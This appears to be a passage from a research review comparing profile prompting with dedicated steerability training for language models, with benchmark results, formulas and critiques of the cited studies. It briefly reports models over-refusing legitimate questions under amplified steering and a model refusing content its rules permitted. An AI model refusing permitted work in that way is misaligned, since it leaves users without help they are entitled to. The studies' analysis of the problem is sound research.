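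Janus failed to follow the preference in 16% of cases, the worst result of any model; most failed in 10% or fewer. Okite and colleagues report this as an 8% increase over the related Mistral 7B. Counting both kinds of failure, Janus failed in 34% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 5%. When the researchers mixed in irrelevant preferences, such as a vegan diet for a question about language technology, Janus's wrong answers rose by 20%, while the other models' rates stayed about the same. This fits the way Lee and colleagues built the training data. Every profile suited its request, so Janus was never trained to ignore an irrelevant one.

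These questions are very different from the open-ended requests that Janus trained on, and each model faced a slightly different set, depending on what it had initially answered correctly. So the result doesn't cancel the 0.24 lead on the original benchmark, but it suggests that the lead depended on the type of profile and request, which is a problem for a method meant to generalise to new profiles.

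In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) reused the 945 requests and the 107 values with newer models. They gave each request four values at random, so a model could no longer guess the profile from the request. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Without profile | With profile in the prompt | Profile gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.58 | 2.78 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.78 | 3.07 | 0.29 |
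| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.36 | 3.97 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.66 | 4.19 | 0.53 |

The two 8-billion-weight models improved by more than half a point with no training on the Janus data. The share of answers that scored at least 3 on all four values rose from 43% to 70% for Qwen3 8B and from 34% to 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's 4.19 is not directly comparable to Janus's 4.17, because the judge and the profiles were different and Janus was not among the models tested here. Luo and colleagues also tested a method that balances the four values without training by adjusting the model's word probabilities as it writes. It added another 0.11 for each of the larger models, so they could still improve beyond what prompting alone achieved.

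## How well prompting alone works, and how to get the most from it

Newer models did better on the Janus requests when prompted with a profile, but how much prompting helps also depends on how good the prompt is. If a carefully trained model is compared with a general assistant given one hastily written line, training will probably win, but the result will mostly reflect the poor prompt.

### How far general models get

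*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 general models could answer as members of particular Reddit communities would. It covers 30 pairs of communities that discuss the same subjects from contrasting positions, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. GPT-4o used comments posted in 2024 to write about 5,500 multiple-choice questions and pick the answer each community would give. The best models matched these answers about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human experts.

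The 81% appears to be a Cohen's kappa of 0.815 between four annotators and GPT-4o. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, not accuracy. The annotators chose between two options, and if each option was correct half the time, a kappa of 0.815 means they agreed with GPT-4o on about 91% of questions. The real gap may therefore be wider than 16 points. On the other hand, the comparison favors the annotators, because the researchers dropped answers from those who didn't know a community but made no similar allowance for the models.

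Scores varied a lot by subject. On abortion, Qwen-2.5-32B reached 81% and Llama-3.2-3B only 28%, while music and technology were hard for every model, perhaps because those communities differ in taste more than in ideology. That is a little discouraging for personalisation, since many user profiles are also about taste.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measured how strongly a prompt can make a model express a value. Ten models answered 500 prompts as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 things, such as benevolence or security. A judge model then ranked each answer among texts of known intensity, and the researchers subtracted the score of the model's default answer, much as in a profile gain. Three groups emerged:

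| Response to prompting | Models |
|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Moderate | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral 3.1 Small |
| Strong | Grok 4, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B |

The weak group mostly resisted negative targets, such as rejecting benevolence. This matters for simulating disagreeable people, but much less for a user who wants short answers. Gemma 3 was also the judge, so its own place in the table may be unreliable.

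The experiments with several values at once are more relevant to profiles. When two values were similar, their effects roughly added up. When they were opposed, models tended to favour one and neglect the other. With five values at different strengths, the one marked as strongly positive largely determined the answer, and the negative ones mostly became weaker. A profile with one emphatic wish and four mild ones may well produce an answer that fits only the emphatic one.

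Kim and colleagues also used prompts to predict how demographic groups answer opinion surveys. Describing a group by its values, rather than just naming it, raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4. Both prompts beat Modular Pluralism, which steers with separately trained models and scored 39% and 43%. But Modular Pluralism doesn't train one model to follow new profiles, so its poor result is weak evidence about dedicated steerability training.

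Newer models also respond readily. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on dilemmas between two values. One dilemma concerned total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. The models answered neutrally, then from the position of someone on each side, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist. For a steerable model, the score S for a value should follow the order

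$$S_{\text{Pro}} > S_{\text{Neutral}} > S_{\text{Con}}$$

It did so in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, including all ten for GPT-5.6 Sol. The seven exceptions were four ties and three small reversals. In a second test, the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let a single value govern all their decisions. That value then ranked first in all 20 cases, even where it had ranked ninth or tenth by default.

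These tests are fairly easy, because the prompt tells the model which side to take, and few users have a single supreme principle. Even so, none of the ten models turned negative on average when asked to criticise self-direction or universalism (concern for all people and nature).

A persona set in the system message can affect a model well beyond its first reply. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a sarcastic persona raised negative emotion by about 3 to 4 points over the first 33 turns for DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models. The effect of a prompt can also vary by language, so a prompt that works in one language needs to be tested again in others. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B shifted strongly with the prompt in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in English but shifted much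 more in the other two languages.

These 2026 studies show that prompted models move a long way in the requested direction, which makes them a serious alternative to profile-trained models. But none of the studies compares a current frontier model with a profile-trained one, so someone still needs to test the two directly.

### Wrong amounts and unrequested changes

A model can change a text in the right direction and still not follow the profile. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error. Miscalibration is too much or too little of the requested change, such as making a text very formal when the user asked for slightly more formality. Side effects are changes the user didn't request, such as doubling the text's length.

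They place each text at a point in a space whose axes are measurable attributes, such as formality and reading difficulty, scaled from 0 to 1. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the user's target and ẑ the model's version. The steering error is the distance from ẑ to z*. If u is the direction from z₀ to z*, with length 1, the error splits into two parts:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|(z^*-\hat z)\cdot u|}{\|z^*-z_0\|}$$

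$$\text{side effects} = \frac{\|(z^*-\hat z)-[(z^*-\hat z)\cdot u]\,u\|}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}$$

The first is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. The second is the error at right angles to that direction, as a share of the change the model made.

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text at 0.5 for difficulty and 0.6 for formality. Difficulty is 0.2 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Formality also moved by 0.2, out of a total movement of about 0.28, so the side effects are about 0.71.

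Strong models produced results close to that invented one. On 2,048 rewriting tasks with four attributes (the other two were length and variety of vocabulary), Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the attributes at random. Larger models were better calibrated, but neither size nor recency reduced side effects much.

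Changing one attribute seems to make the models change others too. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when difficulty and formality had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions. A user whose profile specifies difficult ideas in a casual voice is therefore likely to get worse results than one who wants a difficult, formal text.

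Chang and colleagues then tried three remedies, including better prompts, which improved calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt gave specific instructions on how to make the change and left out the usual warning to leave everything else alone. But side effects stayed severe under every prompt they tried.

The second remedy was best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the 8-billion-weight Llama reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model achieved in one attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. The Llama could evidently produce good answers, but rarely did. Returns then diminished quickly, with each further doubling of N lowering the median by at most 0.031.

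Finally, they fine-tuned the same model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as the penalty. This experiment had only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and these are the average results on texts outside the training set:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
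| One answer, after training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training clearly did better here. A single answer from the trained model beat the best of 128 from the original model, with far less compute per request. However, the gain came entirely from calibration, and side effects rose slightly. (The paper's text reports that side effects fell to 0.121, but that is the best-of-128 figure.) The rise is partly because the original model copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which produces no side effects but also no progress.

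The researchers also found that training nearly closed the gap in side effects between easy requests, which move the two attributes together, and hard requests, which move them apart. I would not say this disentangled the attributes, because the gap narrowed mainly through side effects rising on the easy requests, from 0.216 to 0.322, while they barely changed on the hard ones, from 0.330 to 0.317.

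It is hard to say how much of this carries over to profiles. The same formula was used for the training reward and the test score, but no formula measures whether a beginner will understand an explanation. These results favour training where developers can compute exactly what they want, but most profiles are too vague for that.

### Wording and examples

The cheapest improvement is to rewrite the instruction. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, asked Llama 3.2 3B questions about climate change and tried to make it emphasise one value, such as social justice, without raising three others. They compared prompting with activation steering, which adds a learned direction to the model's internal state as it writes. Their measure subtracts side effects directly:

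$$\text{net effect} = \text{target effect} - \text{spillover}$$

The target effect is how often a judge model finds that the steered answer emphasizes the chosen value more than the default answer does. Spillover is the same rate averaged over the other values.

On 200 questions, prompting had a net effect of 16.9 points and the best version of activation steering 14.0, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). But that was with the plainest of three prompts. On a subset of 50 questions, the researchers tried all three:

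| System message | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Asks the model to emphasise the value | 12.6 |
| Also describes the value and asks for a focus on it | 21.5 |
| Assigns the persona of someone who holds the value | 29.2 |
| (Activation steering, for reference) | 15.3 |

Prompting does slightly worse than the competing method with the first wording, but has nearly twice its effect with the third. For social justice alone, the net effect ranged from 8.0 to 42.7 across wordings. The model and the subset are both small, but a difference this large could reverse the result of many comparisons between training and prompting.

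Wording may matter even more for profiles, because they often contain facts rather than instructions. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) notes that steerability tests usually state the desired behaviour, whereas real profiles seldom do. For example, a model given "I write Python for a living" has to infer that the user wants bare code. A tester can have a language model turn such facts into instructions before the conversation starts. These instructions may be wrong, so the trained model should get the same ones.

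In AxBench, a benchmark that steers models towards 500 narrow concepts, a language model writes a separate steering prompt for each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that these prompts averaged 93 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) collects the AxBench scores, which run from 0 to 2 and combine presence of the concept, fluency and relevance. On Gemma 2 2B, prompting scored 0.731 and fine-tuning on examples of the concept scored 0.714. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.641, or 0.793 with a better training objective. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075, while both LoRA versions scored near 0.6.

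So training could beat a good prompt on the small model, but the larger one made far better use of the prompt. The training covered one concept at a time, with 72 examples each, and it resembles the old approach of one model per user more than it resembles Janus. Training helped even less in *AgentHabit* (2026), which fine-tuned a Gemma model on the recorded work of Anthropic's Opus. The model's similarity to Opus went from 0.604 to 0.601 with SFT and 0.607 with DPO. A prompt that asked for plenty of decorative symbols had a large effect, but adding symbols is much easier than acquiring another model's habits, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

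Examples can convey what a description leaves out. Chen and colleagues compared five prompts: the bare question, 12 examples of the community's answers on other topics, the community's name, 12 examples on the same topic, and the name plus the same-topic examples. For nearly all models, same-topic examples beat both the bare question and the off-topic examples. Adding the name further improved results for the Qwen and Llama models. The two Claude models did best with the name alone, presumably because their training had already covered the communities.

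Putting examples in the prompt also beat fine-tuning on the same kind of material for most of the models Chen and colleagues tried both ways. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, scored 60.7% with examples in the prompt and 56.5% after fine-tuning. The smallest models gained more from fine-tuning. However, GPT-4o wrote the questions and the same-topic examples from the same batches of comments, so some examples may nearly have given away the answer. A real user also rarely has 12 answers ready on the topic they are about to raise.

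### More computation for each answer

Best-of-N sampling needs a way to choose the best answer. Chang and colleagues could compute the steering error exactly, but most profiles require a judge model or a reward model to choose. If the same model also grades the final test, the system will pick whatever that model tends to score highly. The choosing and grading should therefore be done by different models, preferably from different developers.

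Contrastive decoding works on the word probabilities instead. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, start from the observation that a model's training as a helpful assistant can overpower its system message. At each step, they run the model twice, once with the target system message and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. If z<sup>sys</sup> and z<sup>def</sup> are the two sets of logits, the model picks its next token from

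$$p_\alpha = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\right)$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and α sets how much to amplify the difference the system message makes. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary prompting.

In a simplified example, the reply to the professional who wants only the code for the string function can open with either "Sure", which leads to a chatty answer, or "def", which starts the function. With the profile, both have a logit of 2, so each has a 50% chance. With the default message, "Sure" has a logit of 3 and "def" has 1, so the profile lowers "Sure" by 1 and raises "def" by 1. At α = 1, the method applies that shift again, which gives logits of 1 and 3 and raises the chance of starting with code to 88%.

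Dong and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Averaged over the five, the published scores are:

| Benchmark task | Better | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting exact constraints (IFEval, strict accuracy) | Higher | 70.0% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Keeping to an assigned subject (OffTopicEval, combined score) | Higher | 43.9 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Adopting a persona from one statement (Prompt-Steering, 0 to 1) | Higher | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
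| Maths accuracy when playing a weak student | Lower | 67.1% | 29.6% | 17.1% |
| Error in the school grade level of the writing | Lower | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The gains are largest where the system message requires something an assistant would normally avoid, such as getting sums wrong. On exact constraints, the average gain at α = 1 is 3.1 points (the paper's text incorrectly gives 5.2). More than half of that gain comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved by 8.5 points. At α = 2, the average score is lower than with plain prompting.

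In the test of keeping to a subject, exaggeration also made the models refuse more legitimate questions along with more off-topic ones. Average acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 82% to 68% at α = 1 and 56% at α = 2, although the paper's text describes it as stable. Replacing the default contrasting message with a description of the unwanted behaviour, in this case an assistant that answers everything, largely fixed this. Llama 3.1 8B then still accepted 96% of legitimate questions at α = 3 and refused 63% of plainly off-topic ones, up from 18%. For the professional programmer, the contrasting message might describe a tutor who explains every line.

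The method also made accuracy depend less on wording. Across five phrasings of the same constraints, the strict accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% with ordinary prompting and from 65.0% to 68.6% at α = 1. The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the logits, which rules out many commercial services. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

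### A strong prompting baseline

A tester who wants to claim that dedicated steerability training beats prompting should give the prompted model at least the following:

1. A current instruction-tuned model, ideally both the trained model's sibling and the strongest assistant a user could realistically choose.
2. The full profile in the system message, with facts about the user turned into instructions, and priorities stated where wishes conflict.
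3. At least three wordings, including one that describes the desired behaviour in detail and one that assigns a persona. The tester picks the winner on separate development profiles and publishes the scores of all three.
4. A few examples of answers the user liked, if the application would have them. They must not come from the material used to write the test.
5. A best-of-4 result alongside the single-answer result, with a chooser that is not the final judge.
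6. For open models, contrastive decoding with α tuned between 0.5 and 1, reported separately because of its extra cost.
7. A check on qualities the profile doesn't mention, such as length or formality, to catch side effects.

The trained model should get the same examples and number of attempts as the prompted baseline. The human studies show that real users' details are a harder test than invented profiles, so a baseline tuned only on invented profiles may still perform poorly in real use.

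## Comparing trained and untrained versions of the same model

The Janus ablation compared versions of one base model and found that training with the profiles added only 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Later experiments of this kind found larger effects, but their size depends on what the untrained version's prompt contained and how good the base model was.

### Persona tailoring

Ordinary preference data record which of two answers people preferred, but not why. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* uses Llama 3.1 405B to infer possible reasons. Given a request and both answers, the model writes a persona, a one-sentence profile of a user who would prefer the answer most people chose, and another persona for the rejected answer. When someone asks about taking brownies to a cake sale, for example, most people prefer the simpler answer, but a practical user might prefer the rejected one because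 it also covers packaging. To check the personas, GPT-4o chose the answer each user would prefer, and its choice matched the intended answer 91% of the time.

The researchers then trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write an answer from a request and a persona. They used advice questions, dialogues with an assistant, and memory aids for vocabulary. The training sets were small, with 977 SFT examples for advice and only 126 for the memory aids, and about the same numbers for DPO. They taught the model to write only the answers that most people chose. Rewarding the rejected answers usually made the DPO model worse overall, probably because a persona can explain why someone liked a weak answer even when a different answer would be better for them.

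The prompted version received five worked examples and the persona, with no change to its weights. The SFT version learned to reproduce the chosen answers, and the DPO version continued from there. Each competed against the untrained model with five examples but no persona. The judge, an open model called Prometheus, compared answers with the same number of sentences in both orders, and a win counted only if it picked the same answer twice. These are the percentages of wins and losses (the rest are ties):

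| Version | Advice: fit | Advice: quality | Memory aids: fit | Memory aids: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with persona | 58.5–17.7 | 59.2–23.1 | 41.1–28.4 | 45.0–33.5 |
| SFT, with persona | 37.7–32.8 | 24.6–41.0 | 43.6–15.9 | 37.9–18.5 |
| DPO, with persona | 78.0–2.2 | 58.2–23.1 | 78.2–5.5 | 43.6–18.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, no persona | 49.5–18.0 | 51.9–15.0 | 46.6–18.4 | 61.4–11.8 |

DPO on personas clearly produced the best fit. SFT was worse than plain prompting on advice, where it barely beat an opponent that had no persona. The personas probably didn't cause this, because ordinary SFT without them did even worse, losing 50.1% of comparisons on fit and winning 19.4%. The researchers suspect that Llama had already been trained on similar safety data, so it gained little from imitating this dataset's answers.

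The model in the last row was trained with ordinary DPO on the same preference data without personas, and it did not see a persona during the test either. It still won on fit far more often than it lost, so a good part of the success of the DPO version trained with personas must come from better answers in general. The first three rows therefore can't show on their own whether the training improved steerability.

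The ordinary DPO model with the same persona in its prompt is a fairer comparison, since it is close to a matched control. The table below gives the persona-trained model's wins and losses against it. "Common" personas come from chosen answers and "uncommon" ones from rejected answers. Each persona was borrowed from a similar training request to avoid giving away the test answers.

| Test | Fit | Quality |
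|---|---|---|
| Advice, common | 46.7–24.0 | 38.5–31.1 |
| Advice, uncommon | 45.1–23.2 | 35.1–32.5 |
| Dialogue, common | 40.8–33.8 | 35.0–37.0 |
| Dialogue, uncommon | 56.2–22.8 | 48.6–26.8 |
| Memory aids, common | 42.6–26.2 | 40.2–28.2 |
| Memory aids, uncommon | 37.4–30.0 | 42.0–30.6 |
| Dialogue, common, repetitive answers removed | 37.2–40.2 | 32.6–46.0 |
| Dialogue, uncommon, repetitive answers removed | 48.0–30.1 | 39.3–34.9 |

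The persona-trained model won on fit in all six main tests. Its answers were shorter, averaging 5.4 sentences against 7.0, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the result.

The paper reports a 66% average improvement in personalization for uncommon personas. This figure matches the persona-trained model's average win rate in decided comparisons across the tests with uncommon personas, including two that used personas inferred from the test answers. Evenly matched models would each win 50%, so 66% is a solid lead but much smaller than "66% better" suggests. The same calculation gives 60% for common personas.

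The researchers' explanation is that ordinary DPO already favours answers that suit most people, so it serves common personas by default and has more trouble with unusual ones. That is plausible, but the table supports it only for dialogue. The advantage was the same for both kinds of persona on advice, and smaller for uncommon ones on memory aids. (On advice, uncommon personas did show a larger advantage when the researchers inferred them from the test answers.)

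The last two rows correct for a fault in the dialogue models, which repeated themselves without stopping in around 20% of cases. With those answers removed, persona training gave no gain on common personas, where the trained model lost slightly more often than it won. On uncommon personas, it still won more often than it lost. Replacing the original dialogue results with the corrected ones lowers the 66% to 63%.

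The paper sums up fit and quality in one number. If p and q are the shares of decided comparisons won on fit and on quality, its formula simplifies to

$$\Delta PQ = p + q - 1$$

A model can have a positive total score despite losing on quality. In the dialogue test against a model trained with ordinary DPO and given no persona, the persona-trained model won 55.8 to 19.2 on fit but lost 25.4 to 49.4 on quality, for a total of 8.4 points. Some of that loss may be harmless, because the judge rated quality without seeing the persona and may have marked down brief answers written for someone who wants brevity. When both models had the persona, the persona-trained model also led on quality, by 39.3% to 31.5% on average.

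Prometheus is not a very reliable judge of fit. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 62% of 50 comparisons, where guessing would match about 33%. The researchers therefore recruited eight students, who wrote 144 personas for twelve questions on topics such as job searches and rated both DPO models' answers from 1 to 5. On advice, the persona-trained model fitted the descriptions significantly better and answered the questions about equally well. On dialogue, fit improved slightly and answer quality fell by less. Encouragingly, training on a model's guesses helped with descriptions that people wrote. However, each student wrote three personas per question, so many of the personas probably described imagined users rather than the student's own wishes.

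An appendix compares the persona-trained 8B model with its teacher, the 405B model, which received the persona and a few examples in its prompt. The larger model won on fit, by 50.3% to 39.9% for advice and 38.2% to 28.9% for memory aids, but the small model's advice was judged better in general quality, by 45.9% to 39.9%. The small model's results on these two tasks are respectable given that it has a fiftieth of the weights. On dialogue, the larger model won by 83.0% to 5.6% on quality, perhaps partly because of the small model's endless answers.

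### Profile gain before and after training

Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, tested models with and without a profile, so their results directly show the gain from adding one. They chose 50 famous people who differ on subjects such as diet and politics. GPT-4 wrote questions each person might ask and picked the answers that person would probably prefer. It also wrote a profile of each person, about 200 words long, from examples of these preferred answers, without being told the person's name.

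The untrained side was Zephyr 7B, an early open assistant that had already received DPO on generic preferences. For the trained side, Tang and colleagues went back to Zephyr's SFT version and applied DPO with the profiles instead. The two models therefore share a starting point and a training method, but not the data for the last step. The trained model was tested on people it had not seen in training, with two questions for each of the 50. GPT-4 judged the answers:

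| Comparison | First model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Zephyr with profile, against Zephyr without | 45% |
| Trained model with profile, against itself without | 68% |
| Trained model against Zephyr, neither with profile | 47% |
| Trained model against Zephyr, both with profile | 58% |

With about 100 comparisons per row, the margin of error is roughly 10 points, so the profile had no clear effect on Zephyr, and the training had no clear effect without a profile. Even the 58% could be due to chance. But the difference between 45% and 68% is too large to dismiss, and it is the kind of difference needed to support a claim about better steering.

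This is nearly the reverse of the Janus result, where the trained model was good with or without a profile. The training pairs probably explain the difference. Tang and colleagues selected answers that a general reward model rated about equally, and on questions where people disagreed, one person's preferred answer could be another's rejected one. The model could learn little about good writing in general from such pairs, so it had to use the profile to predict which answer was preferred.

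Training separate weights for each person also worked well for that person, but on contested questions the benefit did not carry over to anyone else.

There are two reasons for caution. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, chose the preferred answers and judged the test, and human annotators agreed with its choices only 78% of the time. Zephyr was also unusually poor at using a profile, whereas the larger models in *MATO* clearly improved with prompting alone, which left less room for training to improve them.

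### Weak and strong base models

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) look more closely at how the base model matters. Their main project was a new kind of model that learns during pretraining to take steering signals through a channel separate from the text. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary model to follow steering instructions in its prompt.

That model was Pythia 2.8B, which was pretrained on 300 billion tokens and had no official assistant version. Castillo and colleagues first gave it general assistant training. They then fine-tuned it on about 361,000 conversations in which GPT-4.1 mini answered a request while also expressing an unrelated concept. Each prompt included an instruction to express the concept. The fine-tuning data also included 137,000 ordinary answers, so that the model would behave normally when the prompt contained no concept.

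The test used 100 new concepts with ten requests each. One concept was about connections in electrical circuits. With that concept, an explanation of the string function from the first example might compare the two strings to lengths of wire. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for addressing the request, and for fluency.

| Model and method | Concept | Addresses request | Fluency |
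|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, prompted | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow concept prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia 2.8B, separate LoRA for each concept | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, separate LoRA for each concept | 1.03 | 1.94 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompted | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| SmolLM3-3B, separate LoRA for each concept | 0.95 | 1.96 | 1.49 |

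Fine-tuning more than tripled Pythia's concept score. Better writing in general can't explain this, because the concepts were unrelated to the requests and the model could not have guessed them. The prompted Pythia was able to answer the requests, scoring 1.85 for addressing them, but it mostly left the concept out.

The fine-tuned Pythia also scored higher than either of the better-trained models, Qwen and SmolLM3, did with prompting. It had been trained on this exact task hundreds of thousands of times, with instructions written from the same template as those in the test, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that this favours it. Qwen and SmolLM3 had no such training, but they had been pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens and had received much more assistant training, so they could already follow unusual instructions reasonably well. They were also considerably more fluent, which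 would matter to a user.

Qwen and SmolLM3 did not get the same fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this experiment how much it would add to a good base model. It might lift them above Pythia, but they had only about 0.8 points left to gain on this scale, compared with more than 1.5 for Pythia before fine-tuning.

The LoRA rows do allow a comparison on all three models. Training a separate LoRA for each concept nearly doubled the score on Pythia, but did worse than a prompt on Qwen and SmolLM3. Like the AxBench results for the Gemma models, however, these results are weak evidence about dedicated steerability training because they come from training for one concept at a time.

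The format of the steering signal also mattered in training. A second version of Pythia was trained on the same conversations, but with a short list of labels and their strengths instead of a written instruction. It scored 1.13, well below the 1.61 scored by the version trained with full instructions.

Training also made the steering harder to undo. When later text in the prompt was optimised to remove the concept, the fine-tuned Pythia kept 85% of its concept score, while prompted Qwen kept 26% and prompted SmolLM3 kept 19%. This difference could matter for profiles too, but ordinary users rarely try that hard to override their own instructions. Under a stronger attack that requires access to the model's internals, the fine-tuned Pythia fell to 0.56.

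These are concepts rather than value profiles. An answer scores higher the more fully it expresses a concept, but matching a profile often requires restraint. For example, a beginner wants enough explanation to follow the code, but not an explanation of every character. Even on the simpler question of whether a concept was present, human annotators gave the same score as the judge 60% of the time and the same score as each other 54% of the time.

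### When the prompt is distant or conflicts with the default

Training may be most useful where a model could follow a preference but doesn't. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, a user might say they dislike jazz, talk about other things, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. The models often recommended jazz anyway. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five intervening turns.

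The researchers had Mistral 7B answer such questions with a reminder to consider the user's preference and no other conversation between the preference and the question. They then fine-tuned the same model on these answers, but removed the reminder and inserted up to ten turns of unrelated conversation. On topics left out of the fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model did better without a reminder than the original did with any prompting or retrieval method they tried. The training also helped in conversations with 70 intervening turns, although its examples had at most ten.

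No stronger model wrote the training answers. Mistral could already follow the preference in a short conversation, and training taught it to do so in a long one, so the gain came from using the preference reliably rather than from a new ability to satisfy it. This suggests that repeating the preference, or at least a reminder of it, just before each request could be a simple alternative to training.

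For some models, the reminder alone was nearly enough. On restaurant questions after ten turns, it raised accuracy from 7% to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 50% to 98% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 45%. After 300 turns, the reminder still brought o1-preview to 98% but did not help the other two. All three models are from 2024, and their successors may handle long conversations much better.

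A preference can also conflict with what a model learned in its assistant training. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow written descriptions of the content that an organisation allows. One description, for a public prosecutor's office, permitted discussion of bias in how offenders choose their victims. Even with this description and five examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused to discuss why all the targets in a case were male college students of colour. A version trained only with SFT made the opposite mistake. Writing for a publisher that did not allow alcoholic drinks, it described a bar serving beer and wine. The fully trained model answered the prosecutor, and the bar in its story served juice, coffee and tea.

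Zhang and colleagues score each answer by multiplying its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the description allows the content and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal therefore scores zero, and a helpful answer that breaks the rules scores below zero. Prompting raised scores only modestly, and the gains stopped at around 15 examples. But GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.281 to 0.251 with an alignment prompt, and to 0.222 when the prompt also included five examples. The researchers report that training gave substantially better control than prompting, including with descriptions that the model had not seen. Safety rules are an extreme case, since developers deliberately train assistants to resist some requests. A request for shorter answers should meet much less resistance.

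Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that more training can help even an already instruction-tuned model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a mixture that included real system messages from public collections of custom assistants and 20,000 examples from the Janus data. After SFT and DPO, the model followed system messages better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark they used to test this.

They also ran a comparison close to a matched control, running SFT on pretrained models with either the varied mixture or the same number of examples with generic system messages. The varied data gave consistent but modest improvements, and adding DPO gave large ones. Some of the DPO pairs were the same kind as those used for Janus.

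DPO thus did better than SFT alone in persona tailoring, in the Janus work, and in the study by Mu and colleagues. That last study tested a different kind of instruction, though, using rules that an answer clearly passes or fails, such as a list of banned words. It left out general wishes, such as a humorous tone, which make up much of a typical profile.

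## Comparing small trained models with larger prompted ones

People usually choose between a small model they can train and run themselves and a much larger assistant they can only prompt, rather than between trained and untrained versions of the same model. Earlier results on this choice were mixed. Students preferred Janus to GPT-4, but a prompted 405B model fitted personas better than the 8B model trained on its outputs.

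The outcome combines two effects. Let T be the score of the small trained model, S the score of the same small model with only a prompt, and L the score of the large prompted model. Then

$$T - L = (T - S) - (L - S)$$

The first bracket is the gain from training the small model, and the second is the gain from switching to the larger one. Both gains depend heavily on the test, which helps explain why the published results disagree.

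### PersonaMem-v2

In PersonaMem-v2, a small trained model clearly beats a large prompted one. Jiang and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences, most of which the users reveal only in passing, and had GPT-5 write the conversations. In one conversation, an email mentions frequent sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of a park. A good assistant would remember this when the user later asks where to go on a spring day.

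Each user has a conversation history of about 32,000 tokens, or 128,000 in a longer version padded with unrelated coding and maths help. A question follows the history. In the multiple-choice version, all four options are reasonable but only one suits the user, so guessing scores 25%. In the open version, the model writes an answer and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether it reflects the user's preference. The researchers kept only about 30% of the questions they generated, partly by removing those a model could answer without the history. They set aside 5,000 questions for testing and 18,000 for training, and no user appears in both sets.

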